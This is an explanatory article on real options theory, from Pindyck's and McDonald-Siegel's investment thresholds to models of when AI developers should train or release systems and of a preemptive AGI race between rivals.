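# Real options theory and the timing of AI training and release

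## When is it worth delaying an investment that already looks profitable?

Real options theory is a branch of economics about investments that people can delay but not reverse. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a business or policy decision later, such as building a plant or releasing a product. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Economists developed much of the theory in the 1980s with mines, oil fields and factories in mind, and Dixit and Pindyck brought it together in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In recent theoretical papers, economists use it to analyze when a developer should train or release a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

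*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 1986), one of the founding papers of real options theory, begins with the example of a government that plans to dig a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. McDonald and Siegel argue that the benefits should exceed the costs by some margin before digging starts, because the government can still dig next year if it waits but cannot restore the park's ecology if it digs too early. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the canal if its benefits exceeded the building cost and the lost recreation by any amount. The paper calculates how large the margin should be.

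The money spent on the canal is a sunk cost, meaning money or effort that nobody can recover once it is spent. Selling the asset doesn't necessarily recover it. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, gives the example of a steel mill. Its owner could sell it to another steel company, but will mostly want to sell after steel prices have fallen, when the mill is worth little to the other company too.

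The usual rule is to invest whenever net present value (NPV) is above zero. NPV is expected future benefits minus costs, with later amounts discounted to today's value. Pindyck argues that this rule wrongly compares investing today with never investing. That comparison works if the decision is now or never, or if the firm can reverse the spending. But most firms can also invest later, and they give up this option to delay when they invest.

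### The widget factory

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a minimal example of the effect. A firm can instantly build a factory for $800 that makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

If the firm builds now, the expected price is $100 in every year, so the factory brings in $100 today plus future revenue worth $100/0.10 = $1,000, for a total of $1,100. Subtracting the $800 cost leaves an NPV of $300, so by the textbook rule the firm should build.

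Now suppose the firm waits a year and builds only if the price goes up. At $150 a widget, the factory will then be worth $1,650, which leaves $850 after the building cost. The price has a one-half chance of going up, and if it doesn't, the firm spends nothing. Half of $850 is $425, and discounting by one year gives $386. This is $86 more than the firm would gain by building now, and the difference is the value of waiting, or what the firm gains from being able to delay instead of having to decide now or never.

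It helps to split the averages into the two possible futures, with everything in today's money:

| | Price rises to $150 | Price falls to $50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $800 | −$200 | $300 |
| Wait, then build only if the price rises | $773 | $0 | $386 |

If the price rises, the firm that waited is $27 worse off, because it missed a year's sales and gained only a year's interest on $800. If the price falls, it is $200 better off. Averaging the two outcomes gives the $86 advantage of waiting. This advantage doesn't depend on the size of the good outcome. If the high price were $250 instead of $150, both entries in the high-price column would rise by $1,000, and waiting would still be ahead by $86. The case for delay depends on how bad the bad outcome is and on what the firm gives up by waiting.

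Waiting is less valuable when the factory is cheaper, because the firm would lose less if the price fell and save less interest by paying later. At a cost of $642, waiting and building now are equally valuable. Pindyck shows that below that cost the firm should build at once, because the sales it would miss by waiting are worth more than the protection it would gain. A higher chance of a price rise also favors building now. If the factory costs $800, waiting is better only when that chance is under 88%.

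Pindyck's 2005 paper adapts a larger factory example from the second chapter of his book with Dixit. The factory costs $10,000 and earns $1,000 this year, then either $1,500 or $500 a year forever. Investing at once has an NPV of $1,000 and waiting has an NPV of $2,955, so the flexibility to wait is worth $1,955. Scaled down by a factor of ten, this is the widget factory with a cost of $1,000 instead of $800. The higher cost brings the project closer to breaking even and makes delay worth more than twice as much after adjusting for scale.

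The advantage of waiting doesn't depend on caution about risk, since the firm in the example cares only about averages. Pindyck also supposes that the firm could sell its widgets in advance on a futures market. This would remove the risk of building now, but the NPV of building now would still be $300, and waiting would still be better.

### When the news never stops

In the widget example, all the uncertainty ends within a year. Uncertainty in real markets doesn't end on a set date, and in McDonald and Siegel's model it never ends. Let V be the value of the project if the firm invested today. The firm always knows the current V, but V follows a random walk in percentage terms, with an expected growth rate a and a volatility s, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The sunk cost is I, the discount rate is r, and the opportunity never expires. (How to choose r, and whether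 traded assets can reproduce the project's risk, are separate difficulties.) The firm has to find the threshold V*, the project value at which investing immediately becomes better than waiting.

Call the value of the option F(V). While the firm waits, the option pays nothing, so the whole return on it has to come from its expected rise in value. That rise has two parts:

rF = aVF′ + ½s²V²F″

The first term on the right is ordinary growth. The second comes from the curvature of F: the holder gains more from an upward jump in V than it loses from a downward jump of the same size, because it can always decline to invest. A function of the form F = cV^b, with c a constant, satisfies the equation so long as b solves

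½s²b(b − 1) + ab − r = 0

This quadratic has one positive and one negative root. The negative root would make the option grow in value as the project became worthless, which is absurd, so b is the positive root. b is larger than 1 whenever r exceeds a.

Two conditions at the threshold settle the rest. The first, value matching, is bookkeeping. At the moment of investing, the firm swaps the option for the project minus its cost, and the two must be worth the same: c(V*)^b = V* − I. The second, smooth pasting, requires that the two curves also have the same slope there, so bc(V*)^(b−1) = 1. If they met at an angle, the firm could do better by moving the threshold a little. Dividing the first condition by the second gives V*/b = V* − I, and therefore

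V* = I × b/(b − 1)

Since b/(b − 1) is always above 1, the firm should demand more than its money back.

Suppose the project's value V has no expected growth (a = 0) and a volatility of 20% (s), the discount rate r is 4%, and investing costs 100. Then b = 2, the investment threshold V* is 200, and below that threshold the option to invest is worth V²/400. At V = 150 the firm would gain 50 by investing now, but the option is worth 56.25, so it should wait. At V = 200 the option and the gain from investing are both worth 100, and both curves have a slope of 1.

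McDonald and Siegel derive the same formula in a way that makes smooth pasting easier to understand. They calculate the value of committing to invest when V first reaches some level C, then choose the C that maximizes this value, which is the same level that smooth pasting selects. In this example, where V starts at 100, a commitment to invest at 150 is worth 22.2 today, a commitment at 200 is worth 25, and a commitment at 300 is worth 22.2.

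The threshold climbs quickly with volatility. These figures follow from the formula with a = 0, r = 4% and a cost of 100:

| Volatility | b | Threshold V* | Option value when V = 100 | Chance that V ever gets from 100 to V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 142 | 13 | 70% |
| 20% | 2.00 | 200 | 25 | 50% |
| 30% | 1.57 | 276 | 36 | 36% |
| 40% | 1.37 | 373 | 45 | 27% |

Pindyck gives about 272 for the 30% case, slightly under what the formula yields. Twenty percent is the yearly volatility that McDonald and Siegel quote for the stock market as a whole. By their rule of thumb, the threshold is exactly double the cost when the project has no expected growth and the variance s² equals the interest rate.

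The last column shows that in this model, waiting often means never investing. A project with no expected growth that is worth exactly its cost today has only an even chance of ever doubling in value. A firm that follows the rule perfectly will pass up many projects that would have made money, in exchange for avoiding ones that would have lost money.

More uncertainty therefore makes the opportunity more valuable but the investment less likely. Pindyck sees this in the oil industry of the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen but future prices had become less certain. Oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which are options to drill, while cutting their spending on developing the fields.

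Part of the canal's cost is the lost park, and the value people put on the park can change too. McDonald and Siegel show that when both benefits and costs move at random, the government should wait to dig until the ratio of benefits to costs reaches a threshold. That threshold depends on how volatile the ratio is. If a growing population raised the value of the canal and the park together, the ratio would move less, and the benefits would not need to exceed the costs by as much.

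### What waiting costs

Waiting has a cost, or nobody would ever build anything. In the model, this cost is r − a, the discount rate minus the project's expected growth. Pindyck explains it with an apartment building. The owner's return comes partly from the rise in the building's price and partly from rent. Someone who holds only an option to buy the building benefits from the rise in price but gets no rent. The larger the rent as a share of the return, the more it costs to keep holding the option. Similarly, the holder of a stock option doesn't receive the stock's dividends.

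The threshold is very sensitive to this gap. Keep r at 4% and s at 20%, and change only the expected growth:

| Expected growth a | Cost of waiting r − a | Threshold as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 6.4 |
| 2% | 2% | 3.4 |
| 0% | 4% | 2.0 |
| −5% | 9% | 1.33 |
| −25% | 29% | 1.08 |

As growth approaches the discount rate, the threshold goes to infinity and the firm never invests. At the other end, when the project is losing value fast, the threshold sinks towards the cost itself and the NPV rule comes back. A firm in that position has, in effect, a now-or-never choice, and the NPV rule was always right for those. One example in McDonald and Siegel is a firm with a head start in an industry that other firms need time to enter. As the others arrive they compete the profits away, so the value of the project tends to fall from year to year. (A sudden loss of the whole opportunity,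 which McDonald and Siegel also model, acts like a higher discount rate.)

Zero variance, which McDonald and Siegel name as another case in which the NPV rule holds, is such a case only if the project isn't growing. With growth of 2%, a discount rate of 4% and no uncertainty, the formula gives a threshold of twice the cost, because the firm can put off paying for something that is becoming more valuable. A high threshold therefore doesn't always mean that information is worth waiting for, since some of the delay is due to growth when the growth rate, a, is positive.

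Whether a higher interest rate raises or lowers the investment threshold depends on which quantity the model holds fixed. McDonald and Siegel hold the growth rate fixed, so a higher interest rate makes waiting more costly and lowers the threshold. With a variance of 0.02 and no growth, raising the interest rate from 2% to 5% lowers the threshold from 2.00 to 1.56 times the cost. Pindyck holds the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate (r − a) fixed, so a higher interest rate raises the threshold because delaying the payment saves more. Both calculations are correct, but anyone applying the theory has to decide which of the two quantities would actually stay fixed.

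### Entry, exit and hysteresis

The discussion so far assumes that a firm cannot change course after it invests, but many firms can stop producing. Pindyck considers a factory that can stop and restart for free whenever the price drops below its running cost of 10. The factory costs 100 to build and the interest rate is 4%, so without uncertainty the firm would need a price of 14 to cover the running cost and the interest. At 20% volatility, it should wait until the price reaches 23.8, and at 40%, until it reaches 34.9. Waiting is still valuable even though the firm can stop for free in bad years, because it cannot recover the 100 it spent on the factory.

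But stopping and restarting usually cost money. Avinash Dixit's 1989 paper *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* models a firm that must pay a sunk cost each time it enters a market. In Dixit's central case, entry costs 4, exit is free, and the firm makes one unit a year at a running cost of 1. The discount rate is 2.5%, and the price has no trend and a volatility of 10%.

The full cost of a unit is the running cost plus interest on the entry cost, or 1 + 0.025 × 4 = 1.10. In the textbook account, the firm enters when the price is above 1.10 and, after paying the entry cost of 4, leaves when the price is below 1. Dixit's model also values the option to enter, held by a firm outside the market, and the option to leave, held by a firm inside it. Value matching and smooth pasting apply at each option's threshold, which gives four equations for four unknowns. In the solution, the firm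 enters at a price of 1.47 and leaves only at 0.77.

The exit price is surprisingly low. At a price of 0.80, the firm loses 0.20 on every unit and could leave at no cost, but it stays because returning would cost another 4. It accepts the running losses to avoid paying that again if the price recovers.

When the price is between 0.77 and 1.47, a firm outside the market stays out and a firm already in it stays in. Suppose the price starts at 1.20 with the firm outside. If the price rises to 1.50, the firm enters, and it stays when the price falls back to 1.20. This is hysteresis, the failure of an effect to reverse when its cause is reversed. Within this range, whether the firm is in the market depends on past prices, so it can't be determined from today's price alone.

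Pindyck points to copper mines that companies opened when prices were high in the 1970s and kept running in the mid-1980s, when copper had fallen to its lowest real price since the Great Depression. He cites a model by Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz in which closing and reopening a mine both cost money. He also describes Japanese exporters who entered the American market while the dollar was strong and stayed when it weakened. The theory fits these cases well, but this is weaker evidence than a test would be, because a manager who kept a mine open out of stubbornness, or to protect jobs, would have acted the same way. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes more generally that firms do not invest as soon as the price rises above long-run average cost.

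The wide band also doesn't arise in every model. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, studied a research project whose success is a matter of chance. The firm still starts late, as in Dixit's model, but it may give up early, sometimes while it still expects a profit.

The threshold rule and the account of hysteresis were already in print by the time of the 1994 book. Dixit and Pindyck put these results into one framework and extended them beyond the single firm. Two chapters deal with whole industries, the first under competition and the second with imperfect competition and government intervention. Another covers projects built in stages, such as an aircraft that goes from engineering to a prototype to final tooling, where paying for one stage buys an option on the next. They also treat the choice of how much capacity to add, and end with applications and empirical research.

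## When should a developer or a society without rivals train or release a system?

The widget firm made a single irreversible decision, whereas an AI developer makes several decisions on the way to a widely used system, some much easier to undo than others.

The first step is buying compute, the chips and data centers that train and run models. A developer can sell or rent out chips it doesn't need, but like the owner of the steel mill, it will mostly want to do so when demand has fallen for everyone. Training a model uses up computing time and staff time for good, but the developer can stop a run that is going badly and doesn't have to release the result. If it offers access over the internet while keeping the model on servers it controls, it can later withdraw that access. Withdrawal doesn't undo past harm, and users may have come to depend on the system. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in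 *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, is the hardest step to reverse, because anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A good reason to wait before publishing weights may therefore be a poor reason to wait before training.

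### Buying compute and starting a training run

Few published option models cover the decision to buy compute before demand is known. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. That raises the cost of waiting, since a developer without enough chips loses sales. But a data center lasts for years, so the value of waiting also depends on how far demand could fall later.

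Option theory offers more guidance on when to train. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck 1992) distinguishes two reasons why a firm may not know what a project will cost, and they have opposite effects on when the firm should invest.

One reason to wait is that the prices of labor and materials change. Suppose a project is certain to pay 3.2 and costs 3 today. Next period it will cost 2 or 4, with equal odds, and the interest rate is zero. Investing now gains 0.2. If the firm waits and invests only if the cost falls, it has an even chance of gaining 1.2, for an expected gain of 0.6, so it should wait.

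The other is technical uncertainty, which only carrying out the project can resolve. Suppose a project pays 2.8 on completion and its first stage costs 1. That stage has an even chance of completing the project. Otherwise, the firm needs a second stage that costs 4. The expected cost is 3, so the project fails the NPV rule. But if the first stage doesn't complete the project, the firm can stop rather than spend 4 to receive 2.8. Starting is therefore worth 0.5 × 2.8 − 1 = 0.4, and the firm would learn nothing by waiting.

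A training run involves both kinds of uncertainty. Chip prices and training methods will change whether or not this developer trains anything, which favors waiting. But training may be the only way to learn whether a new method works at full scale or what the finished model can do, which favors starting early. Smaller trial runs can answer part of these questions, much like the engineering studies that Pindyck mentions as an alternative to building at once or giving up. The argument for starting early assumes that the developer will stop if the first results are bad. In the second example, a firm that always finished what it started would expect to lose 0.2.

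*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that adopt AI. A company can deploy the current technology at an irreversible cost, wait, or pay a smaller amount for a pilot. Waiting and piloting both preserve the option to deploy later, but with a pilot the company also learns how the technology works in its own organization.

The longest-standing published argument about when to start a training run is a simpler calculation. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that runs longer than 14 to 15 months would lose to runs that started later with better hardware and algorithms. To see why, suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and uses whatever hardware is available when the run starts. If hardware improves at a continuous rate g, a run of L years achieves an amount of computation proportional to

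L × e^(−gL)

For a given end date, a longer training run has more time to compute but starts earlier, on worse chips. The two effects balance at L = 1/g, where L is the length of the run and g is the annual rate of improvement. According to the forum version of *The longest training run*, the limit is 3.55 years if only hardware improves (a g of about 28% a year), 1.22 years if algorithms also improve, and 2.5 months if budgets grow as well.

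These limits have changed since 2022. The forum post *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* uses a newer estimate of algorithmic progress and puts the limit for hardware and algorithms together at about 10 months. In a later update, Epoch AI gave less weight to growing budgets because developers can add new chips during a run. Developers who buy chips early still go without the better ones that come later.

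This calculation assumes the developer knows in advance how fast everything will improve, so it isn't an option model. Waiting is worthwhile only because of growth, as with a growing project with no uncertainty. The calculation also leaves out technical uncertainty, which would favor starting earlier.

### Testing before release

Suppose a finished system has a 90% chance of being safe. Releasing it is worth 100 to society if it is safe and −2,000 if it isn't, so the expected value of releasing it now is 90 − 200 = −110.

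If the developer instead spends a year on a perfect test and releases the system only if it passes, the expected benefit is 90 a year from now, or 82 today at a discount rate of 10%. If the developer had to release the system now or never, its best choice would be to abandon the system and get zero, so the option to delay is worth 82.

Real tests miss things. Let c be the share of unsafe systems that the test catches, and suppose that it passes every safe one. Waiting is then worth

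(90 − 200(1 − c)) / 1.1

which is positive only if c is above 55%. A test that catches half of unsafe systems is useless here. A pass would lower the chance of harm from 10% to 5.3%, but release is worthwhile only below 4.8%. False alarms make the requirement stricter: if the test also fails one safe system in five, it has to catch 64% of unsafe ones.

A much weaker test can justify delay when immediate release already has a positive expected value. If the chance of safety is 97%, releasing now is worth 37, so it passes the NPV rule. Waiting a year reduces that value by only about 3, and a test that catches 7% of unsafe systems is enough to make up for the loss. With a perfect test available, immediate release is better than waiting only if the chance of safety is above 99.5%.

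### Learning from use

The example assumes that a developer can discover a problem before release, but some problems may appear only in use. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". Whether learning from use favors faster release depends on how society learns and whether it can reverse a release.

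Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models this choice over two periods. In what Gans calls learning by doing, if a system is harmful, the probability that society finds out in the first period equals the share of society that adopts it. In "lab learning", evidence arrives at a fixed rate however many people use the system. Here, an optimist expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and a pessimist expects the reverse. Compared with a society that cannot learn, the first-period pace of adoption changes as follows.

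| | Society can reverse adoption | Society cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist unless the risk is too high |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The release example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose the gain of 100 or the harm of 2,000 recurs each year for two years. Without learning, release is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 4.8%. If full release for a year reveals whether the system is harmful and society can then withdraw it, release is worthwhile up to 8.7%, because society can use what it learns in the first year to avoid harm in the second. (Gans's draft has a sign error in this threshold, so the 8.7% is calculated from the underlying equation.) At the original 10%, society would have an expected loss of 110 in the first year and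 an expected gain of only 82 in the second, so it should not use full release to learn whether the system is harmful.

If society cannot reverse adoption, the best share of users in the first year is 84% when the chance of harm is 3%, and 47% when it is 5%. Without learning, the best share would be 100% when the chance of harm is 3%, and zero when it is 5%.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume lab learning and recommend slow adoption. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none will happen, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% initial chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster would arrive after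 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it, with damage of one to five times the technology's output.

If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. Acemoglu and Lensman attribute the longer wait to the greater damage a more capable technology does when it goes wrong, and to a smaller loss from waiting. That loss, the 4% discount rate minus growth, falls from 1.4% to 0.2%. Faster growth leads the first adopters to start earlier, at about year 9 instead of year 18 by the paper's formula, but it delays the rest. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption throughout.

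Much of the disagreement over pace is about how much a small release can reveal. In Gans's model, a pilot with 5% of users has only a 5% chance of exposing a harmful system. In the release example, the pilot would have an expected loss of 5.5 and would almost always leave the risk too high for a full release. If the pilot were certain to expose a harmful system, the two years together would be worth about 76.

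Guerreiro and colleagues assume something closer to the second case. In their model the first few users are disproportionately informative, so if a test has no fixed cost, the developer should still test a system on some users whenever it looks too risky for full release. They propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs such a trial, then use the results to approve the system or withdraw it. Their real-world example is Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

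A pilot will probably expose flaws that show up in ordinary conversations, but it may not expose harms that depend on scale. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short term but changes people's behavior once it is widely used. Pilots are most useful when the developer can end them. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a case in which the second period has no weight, which makes testing worthless. This is too pessimistic for open-weight models, because a developer can first offer a model through its own servers and use what it learns to decide whether to publish the weights.

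The three papers on adoption don't derive an investment threshold from a randomly moving project value, as McDonald and Siegel do.

### Patches and pivots

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) uses a real options model and treats a developer's releases as a series instead of a single event. The developer privately observes its system's technical and reputational standing, which changes randomly. It can pay a small fixed cost for an easily reversed patch, such as a fine-tune or a price change, or a larger fixed cost for a pivot that is harder to reverse, such as a new base model.

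The value-matching and smooth-pasting conditions determine two trigger points for the developer's standing. The developer issues a patch when its standing falls to the lower trigger, pivots when its standing rises to the upper trigger, and waits in between. It also controls how often it publishes results, and it briefly stops publishing near each trigger.

The model makes five predictions:

- Before a major release, a developer publishes fewer performance and safety results, and they vary less. Both measures jump at the release.
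- Results after releases cluster around two levels, one for patches and one for major releases.
- A company's debt doesn't affect the timing of patches that are easy to reverse.
- Patches become more frequent after a major release, with no similar cluster before it.
- Customer uptake jumps more sharply when the silence before a release is deeper.

Buhai says what would refute each prediction. Steady or rising publication before major releases would count against the first, and an effect of debt on easily reversed patches would count against the third. But Buhai leaves the data collection and estimation to later work, and nobody appears to have published a test. Even if publication did fall before major releases, that would be weak evidence for the model, since staff busy finishing a big release might publish less anyway. The model also measures welfare by the value to the company and its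 customers, so it can't be used to judge whether a pivot is safe for anyone else.

### When delay costs lives

In most of these models, delay costs money. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that delay also leads to more deaths, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligent system might prevent many of those deaths. He compares launching such a system to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

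The simplest version of the argument is a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy so long as

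(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x is below 97%. The limit depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If success added only 20 years of life, it would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows the risk to fall as safety research advances. If it starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die each year, so roughly 2 in every 100 people would die during the wait who would otherwise have survived the launch and benefited. These effects nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk halves every year instead, the best delay is 2.6 years. Very slow progress favors launching at once under these assumptions, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

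Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25% for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause is then about four months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom therefore advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Pindyck's concept of technical uncertainty supports the same order, since some facts about a system emerge only after someone has built it.

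In the models so far, waiting helps because progress is steady and foreseeable. Bostrom's last model is closer to real options theory because the developer doesn't know the risk and runs tests as it goes, so the best plan is a rule for responding to the results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk.

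A pause of a year or so is much shorter than the 40 to 60 years in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, mostly because the inputs differ. In their example, delay means losing some economic growth, and evidence of danger takes decades to arrive. Bostrom assumes that delay means losing lives and that safety improves fastest in the first months. The short pause depends on that early improvement, which nobody has measured for a superintelligent system. Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive, and giving weight to future generations would make a risk of extinction much harder to accept. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that an overall judgment would have to consider other important factors.

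### Waiting to pass AI laws

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) applies option theory to AI legislation. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a real option because they can act now or wait to use their authority until they see where problems arise. Existing consumer protection and product recall powers would apply in the meantime. Rinehart acknowledges that companies experience this wait as regulatory uncertainty. The argument also holds only if a bad law is harder to undo than the harm that might happen without one. A legislature can repeal a law but cannot recall published model weights, so for some releases the same theory favors regulating early.

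## What happens to the value of waiting when a rival may release first?

McDonald and Siegel already allowed for rivals. In one of their examples, someone else may launch a better or cheaper version while an innovator without a patent waits. They model this as a constant yearly chance that the project's value V drops to zero, which the firm adds to its discount rate.

The earlier example assumed no growth, a 4% discount rate and 20% volatility. Adding a 10% yearly chance of losing the opportunity raises the discount rate to 14% and lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.46 times the cost.

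| Yearly chance of losing the opportunity | Threshold as a multiple of cost | Option value when V and the cost are both 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 25 |
| 5% | 1.60 | 17 |
| 10% | 1.46 | 14 |
| 25% | 1.30 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.21 | 7 |

Even a firm that expects to lose the opportunity in about two years should hold out for 21% more than its cost.

A lower threshold for V doesn't always mean an earlier launch, because the rival's version might also wipe out a product already on sale. Suppose the project costs 100. Without a rival, the firm invests once the project would earn 8 a year. If the rival threatens only the unused opportunity to invest, the firm invests at 5.8 a year. If the rival threatens the launched product too, the firm has to discount the revenue itself at 14% and should wait until the project would earn 20.4 a year. A rival's threat speeds up a launch only if launching first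 gives some protection, and a developer has little protection if its customers would leave as soon as a better model appeared.

In this model the rival arrives by chance and doesn't react to what the firm does, whereas real rivals react and may try to preempt each other by acting first. Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied two firms that can each start a research project with an uncertain outcome, competing for a patent whose value changes randomly. For some parameter values, fear of preemption leads one firm to start early, and the other follows later. For others, both firms wait longer than they would if they cooperated, because each is afraid of setting off a patent race. In an earlier draft, Weeds found that they also wait longer than a single firm would.

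### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that this mutual patience breaks down in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do every cognitive task a person can. The players are two states, such as the United States and China. The first to release a system is the leader and pays a sunk cost I. With probability p the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share f. Otherwise it causes a global disaster that costs each side D. The expected payoffs are:

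Leader: (1 − f)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: fpV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss (1 − p)D is the same in both lines, since the follower can't escape a disaster that the leader causes. It therefore cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once V is above the preemption threshold:

I / ((1 − 2f)p)

The leader expects to gain from the release, however, only if V is above what Tan calls the survival threshold:

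(I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − f)p)

Between the two thresholds lies the suicide region, where players race to release a system even though they expect to lose by it.

Suppose the follower gets nothing, the cost is 1, the chance of safety is 80% and D is 10. The preemption threshold is 1.25 and the survival threshold is 3.75. At V = 2, the leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower expects to lose 2. Both would be better off if nobody released, but each would rather lead than follow. If D is 100, the survival threshold rises to 26.25 but the preemption threshold stays at 1.25.

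The players don't both wait for 3.75 because the one who was beaten would lose 2, and each could avoid that risk by releasing slightly earlier, at a loss close to zero. The other would foresee this and plan to release earlier still. This stops only at 1.25, where leading and following are equally bad.

The threshold falls further if a player thinks its own system is safer than the rival's. With no follower's share, it becomes

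(I − D(p_own − p_rival)) / p_own

If the player puts its own chance of safety at 80% and the rival's at 75%, it releases once commercial value reaches 0.625. If it puts the rival's at 70%, the threshold falls to zero, and the player would release a system with no commercial value just to release before the rival. A larger D now speeds up the race. Both players can reason this way, although at most one can be right that its own system is more likely to be safe.

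### Testing the model

V follows the same kind of random walk in Tan's model as in McDonald and Siegel's, but volatility appears in neither of Tan's thresholds. Both thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, so they contain no value of waiting. The survival threshold is the NPV rule with the expected disaster counted as a cost. In the latest version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), Tan acknowledges that volatility drops out and leaves to future research the task of pricing the option to wait.

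In the example, releasing the system has an expected cost of 3, made up of the sunk cost of 1 and an expected disaster loss of 2. With no growth, a 4% discount rate and 20% volatility, a developer without rivals should wait until the expected prize is twice that cost, which happens at V = 7.5. A race that starts at 1.25 is therefore even more premature than it looks in Tan's comparison with 3.75. This rough calculation leaves out any improvement in safety during the wait.

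The cancellation of D is more fragile, because it requires that if one player holds back, the other releases at once and just as unsafely. Tan assumes elsewhere that the chance of safety rises with research time, but compares the two payoffs at the same date. If the rival instead takes another year when one player holds back, and raises its chance of safety from 80% to 90%, the follower's expected loss falls from 2 to 1 and the preemption threshold doubles to 2.5. If D is 100 instead of 10, the threshold is 13.75. A larger disaster again deters the players from releasing first, because holding back makes the disaster less likely.

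Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that doesn't strike expects to survive and a larger D makes striking first less attractive. Whether AGI is different depends on how much safety a player gains by holding back, which Tan's model assumes rather than derives. Tan also cites a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of moving first.

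Tan's pessimism about "warning shots", limited disasters that alert people to the danger, has a similar weakness. Tan argues that they would raise estimates of D, which doesn't affect the preemption threshold. But an accident would probably also make players less confident that their systems are safe. If their estimate of p fell from 80% to 50%, the threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2.

### Sharing the gains and charging for the risk

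One of Tan's remedies is a windfall clause, an agreement to share the gains from AGI, which reduces the loss from coming second in the race. In the example, the suicide region closes when the follower gets 40% of the value, at which point both thresholds are 6.25.

The other remedy is private liability, which doesn't cancel because only the leader pays it. Tan's 2025 version misstates how much liability is required. The printed formula has the follower's share, f, as a factor, so it gives zero liability when f is zero, even though the region is then wide. If P is the liability for an unsafe release, the paper's equations give a preemption threshold of (I + (1 − p)P)/p when f is zero. Setting this equal to the survival threshold gives P = D, or 10 in the example.

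The 2026 version replaces the formula and requires 2D because Tan now compares the race with the choice of a planner who counts the disaster's cost to both players. That planner would release only above 6.25. Counting harm to anyone else would raise the threshold further.

Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral of twice the cost of global ruin, and suggests that a smaller amount would still help. In Tan's equation, the leader pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but Tan proposes in the text that a developer forfeit its deposit for any release without a safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. The deposit can be much smaller than the liability in the equation because a developer that releases without a certificate is certain to lose it. In the example, a deposit of 4 would have the same effect as a liability of 20.

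*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes closing the region by raising p, the chance of safety, instead. An intermediary would arrange deals between developers to share computing power and data, charge a fee and spend it on safety research. If the follower gets 10% of the value in the example, p would have to reach 98.75% to close the region under Kapelko's condition. The plan also backfires if the research it funds improves capabilities faster than safety.

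### When a rival's release is informative

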